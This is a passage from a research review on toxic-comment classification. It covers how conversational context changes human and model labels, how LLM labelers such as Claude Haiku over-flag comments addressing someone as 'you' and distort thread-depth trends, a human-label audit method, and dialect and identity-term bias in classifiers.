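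But accuracy understates the possible gain. Only 16 of the 250 comments were toxic in context, and nine of those looked harmless alone. The imaginary classifier that ignores the parent would catch the other seven and wrongly flag the four comments that looked toxic alone but were harmless in context. Its recall would be 44%, its precision 64% and its F1 0.52. Some of the nine comments probably changed label because three raters are a small group, but the example shows that context can determine the label of many toxic comments while changing few labels overall. The 5-point limit also doesn't apply to AUC, which the experiment measured.

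A shortage of toxic examples explains the result better. Only 59 of the comments labelled without context were toxic, and 60% of the comments went into training, so BERT trained on about 35 toxic comments. With the in-context labels, it trained on about 90. Each test split also had only about 30 toxic comments. Perspective's two scores had standard errors of almost 3 points, so the experiment could hardly have confirmed a gain of 2.6 points.

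Even if the gains from joined text are real, the classifiers may not have used the conversation to interpret the reply. Yue found that replies to toxic comments are more often toxic, so adding the parent comment's insults to the text would improve the ranking a little even if the classifier never related the two comments.

### Finding the comments that need their parent

Xenos and colleagues ran Perspective on the 10,000 news comments in CCC, once on the target comment alone and once with the parent joined to it, and measured the average gap between its score and the share of in-context raters who called the comment toxic. Adding the parent made no visible difference over all the comments. It clearly reduced the error on the comments where context should help most, those whose share of toxic votes differed by at least 20 points between raters who saw the parent and raters who did not.

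This result is expected if context matters for a minority of comments, but it could also have a simpler cause. Context had made most of these comments look less toxic, so anything that lowered Perspective's scores would reduce the error. A harmless parent might lower them just by diluting the rude words. One could test this by joining each target to a randomly chosen parent and seeing whether the error falls as much. Xenos and colleagues did try artificial parents, but they report only that the error still grew with context sensitivity.

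Since context-sensitive comments are rare, the researchers also trained models to find them, a task they call context sensitivity estimation. The best model, based on BERT, had an AUC of 80.5, against 71.7 for a linear regression on weighted word counts. It read only the target comment, and simple ways of adding the parent comment did not improve it.

A model can tell whether a comment needs its parent without reading the parent. Xenos and colleagues suggest this is because some comments, such as "NO!!", are obviously incomplete. The definition of the task probably helps too. In this test, a comment counted as context-sensitive only if context made it look less toxic, so it had to look somewhat toxic on its own. The model may mostly be finding comments that look rude, and an ordinary toxicity classifier might do nearly as well, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

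The researchers then had the model choose 250 comments from the roughly 2 million in Civil Comments. When raters judged these in context, 39.6% turned out to be context-sensitive, compared with 17.2% of 250 random comments. One of the chosen comments was "Is the post implying that the judge is gay?" When raters saw it alone, 83% called it toxic, but only 20% did when they could see that it was a puzzled reply to a crude sexual joke about public officials.

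Part of the gap between 39.6% and 17.2% may come from chance differences between the two groups of raters, which are larger for comments that look rude. But raters also said more often that the parent comment had helped them with the comments the model chose, which suggests that the model does find comments that need context. Using it could save money when collecting more of these comments for training. Xenos and colleagues also improved the model without paying for more ratings, by using it to label extra comments and then retraining it on them.

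### Harder labels on Twitter, small gains on Reddit

In experiments by Menini and colleagues, context appeared to make classifiers much less accurate. They measured performance by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the abusive and non-abusive classes. On labels from people who had seen only the tweet, BERT scored 0.893. On labels from people who had read the preceding tweets, a BERT that was also given those tweets scored 0.756 to 0.766, depending on how many it was given. Abusive tweets were rarer in the in-context data, but this didn't cause the gap, which remained when the researchers trimmed both datasets to the same numbers of abusive and non-abusive tweets.

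Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, cite Menini and colleagues' study as evidence that adding context reduced performance. The study can't show this, because the labels changed along with the input. A fair test would use the in-context labels to compare a BERT that reads only the tweet with one that also reads the conversation. Menini and colleagues did not train a tweet-only version on those labels.

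Their figures show that in-context labels are harder to predict, partly because swear words are a weaker clue to them. Raters who see the conversation can excuse friendly swearing, so a classifier has to learn to tell it from abuse. This one had only about 640 abusive tweets to learn from, and some of the conversations had gaps where tweets had been deleted.

Yu and colleagues made the fair comparison on Reddit. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to sort comments into hate, counter-hate and neutral, using in-context labels throughout. They also trained some versions on comments with lower rater agreement, and trained others first on stance detection, which means judging whether a reply agrees with its parent or attacks it. The scores are F1 averaged over the three classes, weighted by class frequency.

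| Training | Target only | With parent |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| With the less certain comments | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| With stance detection | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| With both | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The parent helped in every row. In the basic version, the gain was largest for counter-hate, whose F1 rose from 0.38 to 0.44.

Yu and colleagues call the gains significant, but their significance tests compare each model with the basic target-only model. The model scoring 0.64 is significantly better than the one scoring 0.58, but the two differ in training as well as input. The increase from 0.58 to 0.61, which isolates the effect of the parent comment, isn't marked as significant. A small real gain is likely because the scores consistently move in the same direction, although all the models were tested on the same set of only about 700 comments.

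The researchers also examined the errors that disappeared when the model could read the parent. In 48% of them, the target alone lacked the necessary information. Others involved negation (27%) or sarcasm and irony (19%). In one exchange, a user asks, "Women can hover?", and the reply says women can't but keep trying and make a mess. The model recognised the reply as hate only when it could see the question. The analysis does not cover any errors that adding the parent introduced.

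Context helped more here than on Wikipedia because of both the data and the task. About 38% of Yu and colleagues' labels changed when raters saw the parent comment, compared with 5% in the Wikipedia set. Counter-hate is also defined by its relation to another comment, so a classifier often can't identify it from the reply alone. The gain of 3 points is small given how many labels depended on the parent, and RoBERTa seems to have used only a fraction of the information that raters got from it.

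### Describing the situation to an LLM

*Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic, 2025) tested four LLMs on 4,500 Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian comments from YouTube and TikTok. One prompt contained instructions and the comment, and the other added a roughly two-sentence description of the video and the people in it. The models had to answer 1 for toxic or 0 for not toxic.

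The paper gives the average rise in recall as 0.12, though the figures in its table average 0.14. The false-positive rate also rose for all four models. About half of the test comments were toxic, which makes the trade-off look better than it would on a real forum. The last two columns therefore apply the same rates to a forum with 80 toxic comments in 1,000.

| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Extra toxic comments caught | Extra false alarms |
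|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.7% → 79.1% | 15.1% → 21.2% | 12 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.2% → 69.2% | 3.9% → 4.8% | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.3% → 78.5% | 9.0% → 13.8% | 15 | 43 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 51.7% → 62.6% | 3.8% → 7.5% | 9 | 34 |

In the test, GPT-4.1 caught 254 more toxic comments but raised 19 more false alarms. On the forum, it would raise almost one false alarm for every extra toxic comment it caught, and the other three models would raise between three and five. All four models are old by late 2026, so newer ones may raise fewer false alarms for each extra toxic comment they catch.

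The video description helped most with comments that are hard to judge on their own. Every model missed "Why did they elect a sick person?" until it was told that the video showed a politician struggling through an interview. But adding the description also made two models flag a harmless joke that a footballer deserved veteran status for a foul.

Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic labelled the comments themselves, knew the videos and used handwritten descriptions, so the prompts may have contained exactly the context they had in mind when labelling. An automatic summary might help less. Even the handwritten descriptions left out relevant details. Many people commented on a man's hair under a video of him throwing money into the street, but the description didn't mention his hair. Because the models answered only 0 or 1, the experiment can't show whether context helped them recognise toxicity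 or mainly lowered their threshold for flagging. The next section covers a separate problem, LLMs' tendency to over-flag comments that address someone as "you".

### Supplying background knowledge

Some posts depend on knowledge of the world more than on an earlier comment. Brook and Markov had an LLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash, write background information for each of 21,480 tweets from the accounts of known hate groups. Most of the hateful tweets in this collection are implicit. The prompt asked for neutral information about people, events and implied meanings, and didn't mention hate speech. The researchers then gave the background to a smaller classifier in four ways:

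| Method | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| No background | 0.72 |
| Separate vectors for tweet and background, side by side | 0.75 |
| Background appended to the tweet's text | 0.73 |
| Background vector fed into the encoder with the tweet's words | 0.71 |
| LLM rewrites the tweet to include the background | 0.71 |

Separate vectors probably worked best because the tweets were much shorter than the backgrounds. The average tweet had 17 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the average background had 78, so the tweet made up less than a fifth of the joined text. But in Menini and colleagues' experiments, a recurrent network did better when it read the tweet and its context as a single text, so separate encoding isn't the best design in general.

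The LLM's background knowledge was only slightly better than vectors from ConceptNet, an older database of everyday concepts, which scored 0.74. Background knowledge helped more with misogynous memes, where it raised macro F1 from 0.79 to 0.85, but Gemini reached 0.86 when the researchers asked it to classify the memes directly.

The background improved results on tweets modestly, but it also introduced many new errors. The best classifier missed 158 hateful tweets that it had caught without the background, and flagged 187 harmless ones that it had let pass. One of the harmless tweets warned readers what becoming a "groyper", a follower of a far-right movement, does to a person's life. The background linked groypers with hateful ideas, and the classifier then labeled the warning as hate.

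### Whole threads and new labels in 2026

The dataset ToxiREX gives classifiers more of the conversation than a single parent comment. Schouten and colleagues built it from an existing collection of Reddit threads in English, Arabic, Turkish, Spanish, German and Dutch. GPT-4o labelled about 125,000 comments for training, and three fluent speakers of each language labelled a test set of just under 3,000. The labels mark toxicity and record what a comment implies, about whom, and whether its author seems to believe or want it.

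As a baseline, the researchers trained XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, to process a whole chain of replies at once. They put a special token after each comment and predicted that comment's labels from the vector at its token. This labels every comment in the chain in one pass, whereas a classifier that takes one parent and one target at a time processes most comments twice.

On toxicity, GPT-4o reached an average F1 of 0.77 without any examples and XLM-R reached 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing labels in proportion to their frequency. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it had also selected the threads, which excluded conversations in which it detected nothing hateful. Describing the implied claim was harder. On 47 English comments, GPT-4o's description matched one of the raters' in 10 cases and was close to one in 13. It found no toxic implication in 14 cases and described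 a different one in the other 10. Both models received the whole chain, so these scores don't show how much the context contributed.

The human raters often disagreed too, with an average kappa of 0.42 on whether a comment was toxic. Schouten and colleagues examined the raters' answers on the same 47 comments and argue that many apparent disagreements are defensible readings. All the raters gave the same answer for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After the researchers corrected slips and counted answers that could both be right as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. For example, one comment about the earthquake in Turkey implied both that Muslim Turks had suffered harm and that President Erdogan had behaved badly, and different raters recorded different implications.

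This is a good reason to compare a model's explanation of a comment with each rater's reading. It doesn't explain the low agreement on toxicity itself, because the analysis included only comments whose toxicity the raters had agreed on. The raters also classified their own disagreements, so they may have been generous.

Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, trained multilingual models on 7,388 English and Danish pairs of comments, most of them from Twitter. The models predicted whether a reply was hateful, whether it was constructive, and whether it agreed with the parent comment. The best model had an average F1 of 82% when the input included the parent comment, joined to the reply by a separator, and 81.6% when it didn't.

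The tiny difference is surprising, because whether a reply agrees depends on the comment it answers. Many replies probably reveal their stance in their own words, such as "exactly" or "nonsense". An average over three tasks can also hide a larger gain on one of them. The labels were also noisy, which makes a small improvement hard to see. On the English tweets, Dencker and colleagues measured a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.45 to 0.50.

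### When context is worth its cost

Adding the parent comment more than doubles the text a classifier has to read, as it does for raters. The relative increase is smaller for an LLM, whose prompt already contains instructions. According to Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic's price table, adding video descriptions raised the cost by 27% to 34%. For GPT-4.1, the cost of classifying 4,500 comments rose from $1.33 to $1.77. This increase is negligible for a small forum, but at the 500 million requests a day that Perspective once handled, the descriptions would add about $49,000 a day.

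A description of the video or article is usually the context that takes the least work to prepare, because the same description can be used for every comment below it. The parent comment is most useful where people argue about hateful comments, since a classifier can't reliably separate hate from counter speech without it. A classifier trained on out-of-context labels is unlikely to benefit much from either, because those labels don't teach it to use context, so its developer would first need to collect in-context labels.

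A forum could also run a low-compute classifier on every target comment and look at the context only when it flags one. In the invented forum from the first section, it would read the context of 152 comments instead of 1,000. This method could clear false alarms such as swearing among friends, which were common in the Twitter data. But it would miss toxic comments that look harmless alone, which made up nine of the 16 toxic comments in the small Wikipedia set. Xenos and colleagues' model for finding context-sensitive comments has a similar weakness, because it looks for comments that context makes less toxic.

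If a forum gave the classifier the context of every reply to a flagged comment, the classifier would catch some of the toxic replies it now misses. This would take little extra computation, since the forum has already scored the parent comments. The classifier would still miss "Pigs Are People Too", which was a reply to a harmless question about a lesbian user. A forum has to supply the context for every comment to catch remarks like that.

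## Using a large language model to label toxicity

Researchers who measured toxicity with Perspective now need another tool, and many will use an LLM. An LLM needs no training on labelled comments, because the prompt can define toxicity. But much of what researchers believe about online arguments, such as that longer discussions are more toxic, came from Perspective's scores. Yue found that LLM labels did not show the same patterns as human ratings, largely because LLMs too often label a comment toxic when it addresses someone as "you".

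### The question, the answer and the cut-off

To use an LLM as a labeler, a researcher writes a prompt and a rule for turning the answer into a label. Yue's main prompt contains the comment and the four options given to Civil Comments raters: very toxic, toxic, hard to say and not toxic. The model outputs the letter of one option, and either of the first two counts as a flag. Other prompts contain a yes-or-no question or call for a rating from 0 to 100, in which case the researcher flags every comment above a cut-off. With an open model, the researcher can also read the probability of each letter and add the probabilities of the two toxic options.

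A false-positive rate for GPT-4o means little without the prompt and the cut-off, which can change it more than tenfold. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4o 30,000 news comments that human raters had not labelled toxic. It flagged 7.5% of them when asked a yes-or-no question. When asked for a rating from 1 to 5, it gave 18% of them a 3 or more, but only 1.7% a 4 or more.

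Hartmann and colleagues recommend that researchers who use an LLM to judge toxicity publish its system prompt and parameters. They also recommend open models with fixed versions, because a company can change a hosted model without notice. After one such change to Perspective, the number of texts it labelled toxic in a well-known test set fell by 49%.

One way to choose a cut-off is to flag the same share of comments as human raters. Another is to have people label a few hundred comments and pick the cut-off that best matches their labels. Without adjustment, Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, flagged 22% of the comments in Yue's study, while raters called 7.6% toxic. If Haiku had the same error rates on the invented forum, where 80 of 1,000 comments are toxic, it would catch 52 of the toxic comments and wrongly flag 173 others.

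### False alarms on "you"

Yue compared the labels of seven LLMs with the raters' majority vote on 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments. Haiku and the open model Qwen labelled all the comments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and four other open models labelled only the comments under a 5% sample of the articles.

The table shows how often each labeler flagged comments that most raters considered non-toxic. "Second-person words" are "you", "your" and related forms. The single rater is drawn at random from each comment's raters and compared with the majority of the others.

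| Labeler | No second-person words | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Single human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Haiku | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Sonnet | 16.5% | 51.5% |

The increase also appears among comments of similar length, so the fact that longer comments are more likely to contain "you" does not fully explain it. Some comments with "you" are rude even though most raters did not mark them as toxic. But among comments that no rater marked as toxic, insulting or otherwise offensive, Haiku's false-positive rate still rises from 8.3% without "you" to 42.9% with it. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

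The high flag rate explains only part of this. When Yue made each LLM flag as many comments as the raters did, each was still 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag a harmless comment with at least four second-person words as one with none.

Wang and colleagues studied eleven older LLMs and found many false positives that offensive words can't explain. About 70% of the comments that GPT-4o wrongly labeled toxic on the yes-or-no question contained no offensive term. They attribute some of these errors to topics that the models associate with toxicity. GPT-3.5 Turbo's false-positive rate was 2.1% when a prefix attributed the comment to a Republican in a discussion about politics, compared with 1.0% with a neutral prefix. They did not test pronouns, but several of their examples of false positives, such as "Can you read?" and "Yes you are," address someone.

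### How false alarms become a trend

Replies tend to address a specific person more often than opening comments do. Among the comments that raters considered non-toxic, 23% of opening comments contained a second-person word, compared with 61% of comments at least six replies down. A labeler that too readily flags comments containing "you" as toxic will therefore over-flag deep replies, making the discussion seem to become more toxic as it goes on.

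| Pattern in the news comments | Raters' majority | Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Change in toxic share per reply level | −0.12 points | +0.93 points |
| Change in toxic share when thread length doubles | +0.15 points | +1.93 points |
| Toxicity of replies to toxic comments, relative to other replies | 2.39 times | 1.80 times |

Over five reply levels, toxicity trends up by 4.7 points in Haiku's labels and down by 0.6 in the raters' labels. Haiku's false rise disappears when Yue compares only comments with the same number of second-person words. The ratio in the last row is lower because Haiku flags so many comments that the difference between the two kinds of reply shrinks.

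An invented example shows why it matters where a labeler makes its errors. Raters call 100 of 1,000 opening comments and 80 of 1,000 replies toxic, a drop of 2 percentage points. The labeler catches 75% of the toxic comments in both groups but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless opening comments and 20% of the harmless replies.

| | Opening comments | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic according to raters | 100 | 80 |
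| Toxic and flagged | 75 | 60 |
| Harmless but flagged | 90 | 184 |
| All flagged comments | 165 | 244 |

The labels show a rise of 7.9 points, from 16.5% to 24.4%. If the 274 false positives were spread evenly, the labeler would wrongly flag about 15% of the harmless comments in each group, and the labels would show a fall of 1.2 points. This is the true fall of 2 points multiplied by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate, 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60. Errors spread evenly across groups shrink a measured trend but don't reverse it as long as recall is higher than the false-positive rate.

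Yue proves a general version of this for any such trend:

labeler's trend = (recall − false-positive rate) × raters' trend + effect of uneven false alarms + effect of uneven recall

In the example, this is −1.2 + 9.1 + 0 = 7.9. If the false alarms were spread evenly, the replies would have about 45.5 fewer and the opening comments about 45.5 more. Each group has 1,000 comments, so each difference adds 4.55 points, for a total of 9.1. On the news comments, Haiku's trend exceeds the raters' by 1.05 points per level, and uneven false alarms account for 0.94 of this.

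Errors of this kind can change a study's conclusions. Yue drew samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments and checked whether toxicity rose with depth, fell or did neither. Haiku's labels led to a different conclusion from the raters' labels in 70% to 100% of the samples. The raters' labels also showed one news site to be clearly more toxic than the other in 74 pairs, and Haiku's labels reversed the order in 16 of these.

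### Changing only the pronouns

Comments with "you" may differ from others in many ways, such as containing more disagreement. To isolate the effect of the word, Yue took all 24,116 comments in the 5% sample that contained a second-person word and replaced "you" with "they" or "them", and "your" with "their". Haiku labelled the originals and the rewrites in shuffled order. The gap between its depth trend and the raters' fell from 1.23 to 0.40 points per level. When Yue compared only comments within the same thread, the gap disappeared.

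Changing "they" to "you" had the opposite effect, raising Haiku's flag rate from 9.8% to 14.6% in clearly non-toxic replies that were at least two levels down and originally contained no "you".

The replacement rule sometimes produces bad grammar, such as "I bet them're wrong", which might affect the labels. So Yue also had Sonnet paraphrase comments twice, keeping their tone but using "you" in one version and the third person in the other. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the "you" versions and 18.1% of the third-person versions, about the same difference as with the replacement rule.

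These experiments show that the pronoun causes flags, but not that every such flag is wrong. For example, Haiku flagged "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" but not its rewrite. None of the raters called the original toxic, though many readers would take it as an insult, and insulting someone directly is arguably ruder than insulting a third person. If 30% of readers would call a comment toxic, a panel of four will include none of them 24% of the time. Nobody rated the rewritten comments, so it is unclear how much less toxic people would find them. Individual raters respond only weakly to "you" in the original comments, which is better evidence that most of these flags are errors.

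Yue told Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic, but the gap between Haiku's trend and the raters' grew from 1.24 to 1.50 points per level. With extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering, the gap grew to 2.07. Adding eight labelled examples to the prompt slightly improved Haiku's agreement with the raters but widened the gap to 1.53.

Examples can also reduce agreement. *SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) tested commercial LLMs on posts that people had sorted into hateful, offensive and normal. Adding 16 examples lowered GPT-4o-mini's macro F1 from 0.50 to 0.29.

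Changing the answer format helped more. Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100, and Yue set the cut-off to flag as many comments as the raters did. The gap was then 0.39, a third of its size on the same sample with the four-option question. Part of the improvement may come from the definition of toxicity, which also changed. Cut-offs that flagged from 2% to 30% of the comments still left a false rise.

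The open models did better. At the raters' flag rate, four of the five had gaps of 0.18 to 0.26, and Gemma's was too small to distinguish from zero. The Claude models are the only commercial LLMs in the study, so GPT or Gemini models may not create a false rise of the same size.

### Do raters who saw the conversation agree?

Civil Comments raters saw each comment alone, so they may have missed insults that are clear only from the parent comment. If such insults are more common deep in a thread, some of Haiku's rise could be real. Haiku wasn't given the parent comment either, but it may have treated the word "you" as a sign of a quarrel.

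Showing Haiku the parent comment made the false rise larger. Among replies, the gap between its trend and the original raters' trend grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. Sonnet's gap barely changed, while Qwen's grew from close to zero to 0.72. When Haiku was shown the parent, changing the pronouns in both comments removed only 25% of its gap among replies where either comment addressed someone. The models therefore seem to react to other features of an exchange as well.

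The fairest test uses CCC, the set of about 10,000 news comments whose new raters did see the parent comment. Toxicity falls by 0.13 points per level under their labels but rises by 1.92 under Haiku's, which were also made with the parent in view. This supports Yue's conclusion, but the two sets of labels are hard to compare. The raters called only 1.2% of the replies toxic, while Haiku flagged 30%, so the raters would miss a rise in mild rudeness.

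Two other signs suggest that harmful content may become slightly more common deeper in a thread. Among comments that the original raters considered non-toxic, the share that the platform had rejected rises by 0.25 points per level, and the share that at least one rater had marked as an identity attack rises by 0.12 points. But Haiku's false-positive rate on these comments rises by 1.02 points per level, at least four times as fast as either share.

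Yue also tested Haiku on four datasets from other forums. One Reddit dataset is labelled for abuse, and its annotators judged posts in the context of the thread. A second Reddit dataset and one from the social network Gab are labelled for hate speech, and their annotators read the whole conversation. The fourth dataset contains personal attacks on Wikipedia talk pages. For the figures below, Haiku answered each dataset's own question, such as whether a post is hate speech. The second column gives the share of harmless comments with a second-person word that Haiku flagged, minus the share it flagged of those without one.

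| Dataset | Extra false alarms on "you" | Raters' trend per level | Haiku's trend per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| News comments, toxicity | 16.9 points | −0.12 | +0.93 |
| Reddit, abuse | 5.4 points | +0.41 | +0.12 |
| Reddit, hate speech | 2.9 points | −2.52 | −1.19 |
| Gab, hate speech | 5.9 points | −1.95 | −1.01 |
| Wikipedia, personal attacks | 7.8 points | +3.74 | +3.06 |

Haiku over-flagged "you" on every forum, but the news comments were the only one where its labels showed a rise while raters saw a fall. On the other forums, its labels showed the right direction but understated the trend, mostly in the way that evenly spread errors would. Haiku did not over-flag "you" in a dataset of conversations between people and chatbots.

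Haiku read each forum post without its parent, while the annotators of the Reddit and Gab datasets could see the conversation. Some of Haiku's extra false alarms may come from this missing context, since a reply containing "you" is often hard to judge alone. When Yue asked Haiku about toxicity instead of hate speech, the extra false alarms rose to between 11 and 28 points. These figures are less useful because the datasets label hate speech, so flagging a toxic insult that isn't hate speech counts as a false alarm.

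The in-context datasets support the claim that Haiku flags direct address as toxic too often. They give much less support to the claim that its labels show toxicity rising when it isn't, because that claim rests on a single archive of news comments.

### Why high agreement is not enough

Researchers usually check an LLM labeler by comparing its labels with people's on a few hundred comments. Leonidou and colleagues, for example, had three of the authors label 500 Mastodon conversations and found that GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with their majority labels more often than Claude and Gemini did. This comparison helps in choosing between models, but it doesn't show whether the errors depend on the length or shape of a conversation. DeTox-Fed uses both as features, so it could learn any such bias from its labels.

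Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, depends only on how many errors of each kind a labeler makes. In the two-group example, it is 0.38 both when the false alarms are concentrated in the replies and when they are spread evenly. But the labels show a rise of 7.9 points in the first case and a fall of 1.2 points in the second.

A labeler can have a very high kappa and still reverse a trend. Suppose another labeler makes 24 errors on the same 2,000 comments, missing 12 toxic opening comments and wrongly flagging 12 replies. Its kappa is 0.93, but it flags 88 opening comments and 92 replies, so its labels show a small rise where the raters' labels show a fall. For the news comments, Yue calculates that a labeler with a kappa of 0.9 that flags the same share of comments as the raters could produce any trend from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level.

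These worst cases assume that every error falls where it does the most damage. In practice, a higher kappa usually came with a smaller distortion of the depth trend, and no labeler with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed any trend that Yue tested. But the LLMs' kappas on the news comments were only 0.10 to 0.33, below the single human rater's 0.43. At the raters' flag rate, the two Claude models had the highest kappas and also the largest false rises, though Haiku's lead over two of the open models was only about 0.01. A low kappa is a good reason to distrust a labeler, but a trend can still be wrong when the kappa is high.

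Correcting for the average error rates can make the result worse. The standard method divides the labeler's trend by recall minus the false-positive rate, which undoes the weakening caused by evenly spread errors. But it also enlarges the part of the trend caused by uneven errors. In the example, it turns the false rise of 7.9 points into one of 13.2. On the news comments, it raises Haiku's trend from +0.93 to +2.02.

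### Correcting the result with human labels

Yue's remedy, Threadsafe, uses the LLM to decide which comments people should label, then uses their labels to correct the result. Suppose a model predicts that 300 of 1,000 replies are toxic. People label 100 randomly chosen replies and find 8 toxic ones, where the model predicted 30. The model's count is therefore 22 too high per 100 replies, or 220 too high overall, and subtracting 220 from 300 gives a corrected estimate of 80. Bad predictions make this estimate less precise, but they don't make it systematically too high or too low.

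A random sample wastes labels on comments that hardly affect the trend. Threadsafe first has people label a small pilot sample, then trains a simple statistical model to predict their labels from the LLM's answer, the scores of other classifiers and the comment's place in the conversation. It then selects comments in four rounds, retraining the model each time. It is more likely to select comments that have a large effect on the trend and whose predicted labels are uncertain. For the depth trend, comments far above or below the average depth have the largest effect.

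Since some comments are more likely to be selected than others, the correction has to give each one the right weight. A comment with a 1-in-50 chance of selection stands for 50 comments, and one with a 1-in-5 chance stands for five. Leaving aside the pilot sample and the successive rounds, the estimated number of toxic comments is:

sum of all predictions + sum over labelled comments of (human label − prediction) ÷ chance of selection

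When the estimate is of a trend, each comment also gets a weight based on its depth or the length of its thread. Yue proves that the estimate is correct on average for any labeler, even one designed to mislead the audit.

Yue tested the method by simulation on datasets that people had already labelled in full. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the raters' true value about 95% of the time. For the depth trend on news comments, the typical margin of error was 1.34 points per level with 250 human labels, 0.54 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 8,000. So 1,000 labels are enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93, but even 8,000 can't distinguish the raters' slight fall from no trend. A plain random sample would need nearly four times as many human labels to reach the same precision on the trends tested. Measuring whether toxic comments attract toxic replies takes more human labelling, because people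 have to label both comments in each pair.

A label here means the majority vote of a panel. Most comments in the archive had four raters, so 1,000 labels take about 4,000 individual judgements. Many research projects can afford that, but a small forum that wants a quick estimate can't.

A simpler audit can be enough to answer a simpler question, such as how many of an LLM's flags are wrong. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) used an LLM to label conversations between software developers and an automatic validator to select doubtful labels for human review. People then checked 5,000 of the 122,883 conversations the validator had not selected. Of the 200 that the LLM had labelled toxic, seven (3.5%) were not. This is the share of flags that are wrong, although the paper calls it a false-positive rate. The equivalent figure for Haiku on the news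 comments is about 78%, but the comparison favours the GitHub system because the validator had already removed the doubtful cases.

The GitHub audit also found four toxic conversations among 4,800 that the LLM had labelled non-toxic. Three were disputes over an issue or proposed code change that someone had closed without resolving it. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a researcher studying how such closures affect developers would need people to label more conversations about them.

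An audit can be no more accurate than the human labels it uses. If the raters see each comment without the surrounding conversation, Threadsafe estimates the trend those raters would report, which leaves out the insults they miss.

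## Taking account of who speaks and about whom

Even with the whole conversation, a rater or classifier may lack information about who wrote a comment or what the writer's community considers rude. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, give the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which in African American English means "I saw him yesterday". Perspective scored the first sentence 95% for toxicity and the second 6%. The parent comment wouldn't help, because the missing context is knowledge of the dialect.

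### Identity terms and dialect

Jigsaw's early classifiers gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that named a group, such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. At that rate, more than half of the comments containing "gay" would be toxic:

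toxic share of comments with "gay" = 3% × 9.6% ÷ 0.5% ≈ 58%

With so few harmless examples, the classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

The researchers added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used identity terms harmlessly. They matched the passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting identity terms into toxic and non-toxic phrases. AUC on these sentences rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while adding the same number of random passages lowered it to 0.946. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed.

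AUC can also hide this kind of bias. Dixon and colleagues imagine a classifier that scores every comment containing the word "short" too high. Among those comments, the toxic ones still mostly rank above the harmless ones, so the AUC is 0.93. It falls to 0.79 only when those comments are pooled with comments about other groups. Comparing false-positive rates between groups at a single threshold shows the bias more directly.

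Raters' labels are already biased against African American English. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on 24,783 tweets that crowd workers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and estimated the dialect of tweets from their vocabulary. The classifier labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in what the paper calls White-aligned English.

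Yet the classifier was more accurate on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. That accuracy is possible with a false-positive rate of 46.3% only if raters had labelled at least 87% of the dialect's tweets offensive, so that the classifier's flags usually matched the raters' labels. If some of those labels were wrong, the true false-positive rate was even higher.

Sap and colleagues then asked new crowd workers whether each tweet could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers were "yes" when workers saw only the text. This fell to 33.1% when the researchers named the dialect in the instructions, and to 30.1% when they encouraged workers to consider the author's likely race. Information about the speaker changes the labels, but the experiment doesn't show that the lower figures are more accurate. Three quarters of the workers were white, some may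 have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and the researchers did not compare their answers with those of people who speak the dialect.

The problem persists in at least one classifier still in use. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that toxic-bert, one of the Detoxify models, gave African American English toxicity scores that were on average 1.8 times as high as those for standard American English.

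The evidence on LLMs is less direct. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score answers during the training of an LLM. These models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American texts. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open-weight LLMs favored standard English when continuing text written in African American English. This tendency could also erase a speaker's voice in a rewrite. Neither result shows how often an LLM would flag a harmless tweet in the dialect as toxic.

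### Reclaimed and quoted slurs

Some members of a group reclaim slurs against it, using them among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship. A classifier trained mostly on abusive uses of these words will flag the reclaimed uses too. Hartmann and colleagues cite Dias Oliva and colleagues' 2021 study of drag queens' tweets as evidence that Perspective disproportionately flagged LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs. Detoxify has the same weakness. According to its documentation, which Hartmann and colleagues quote, it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author".

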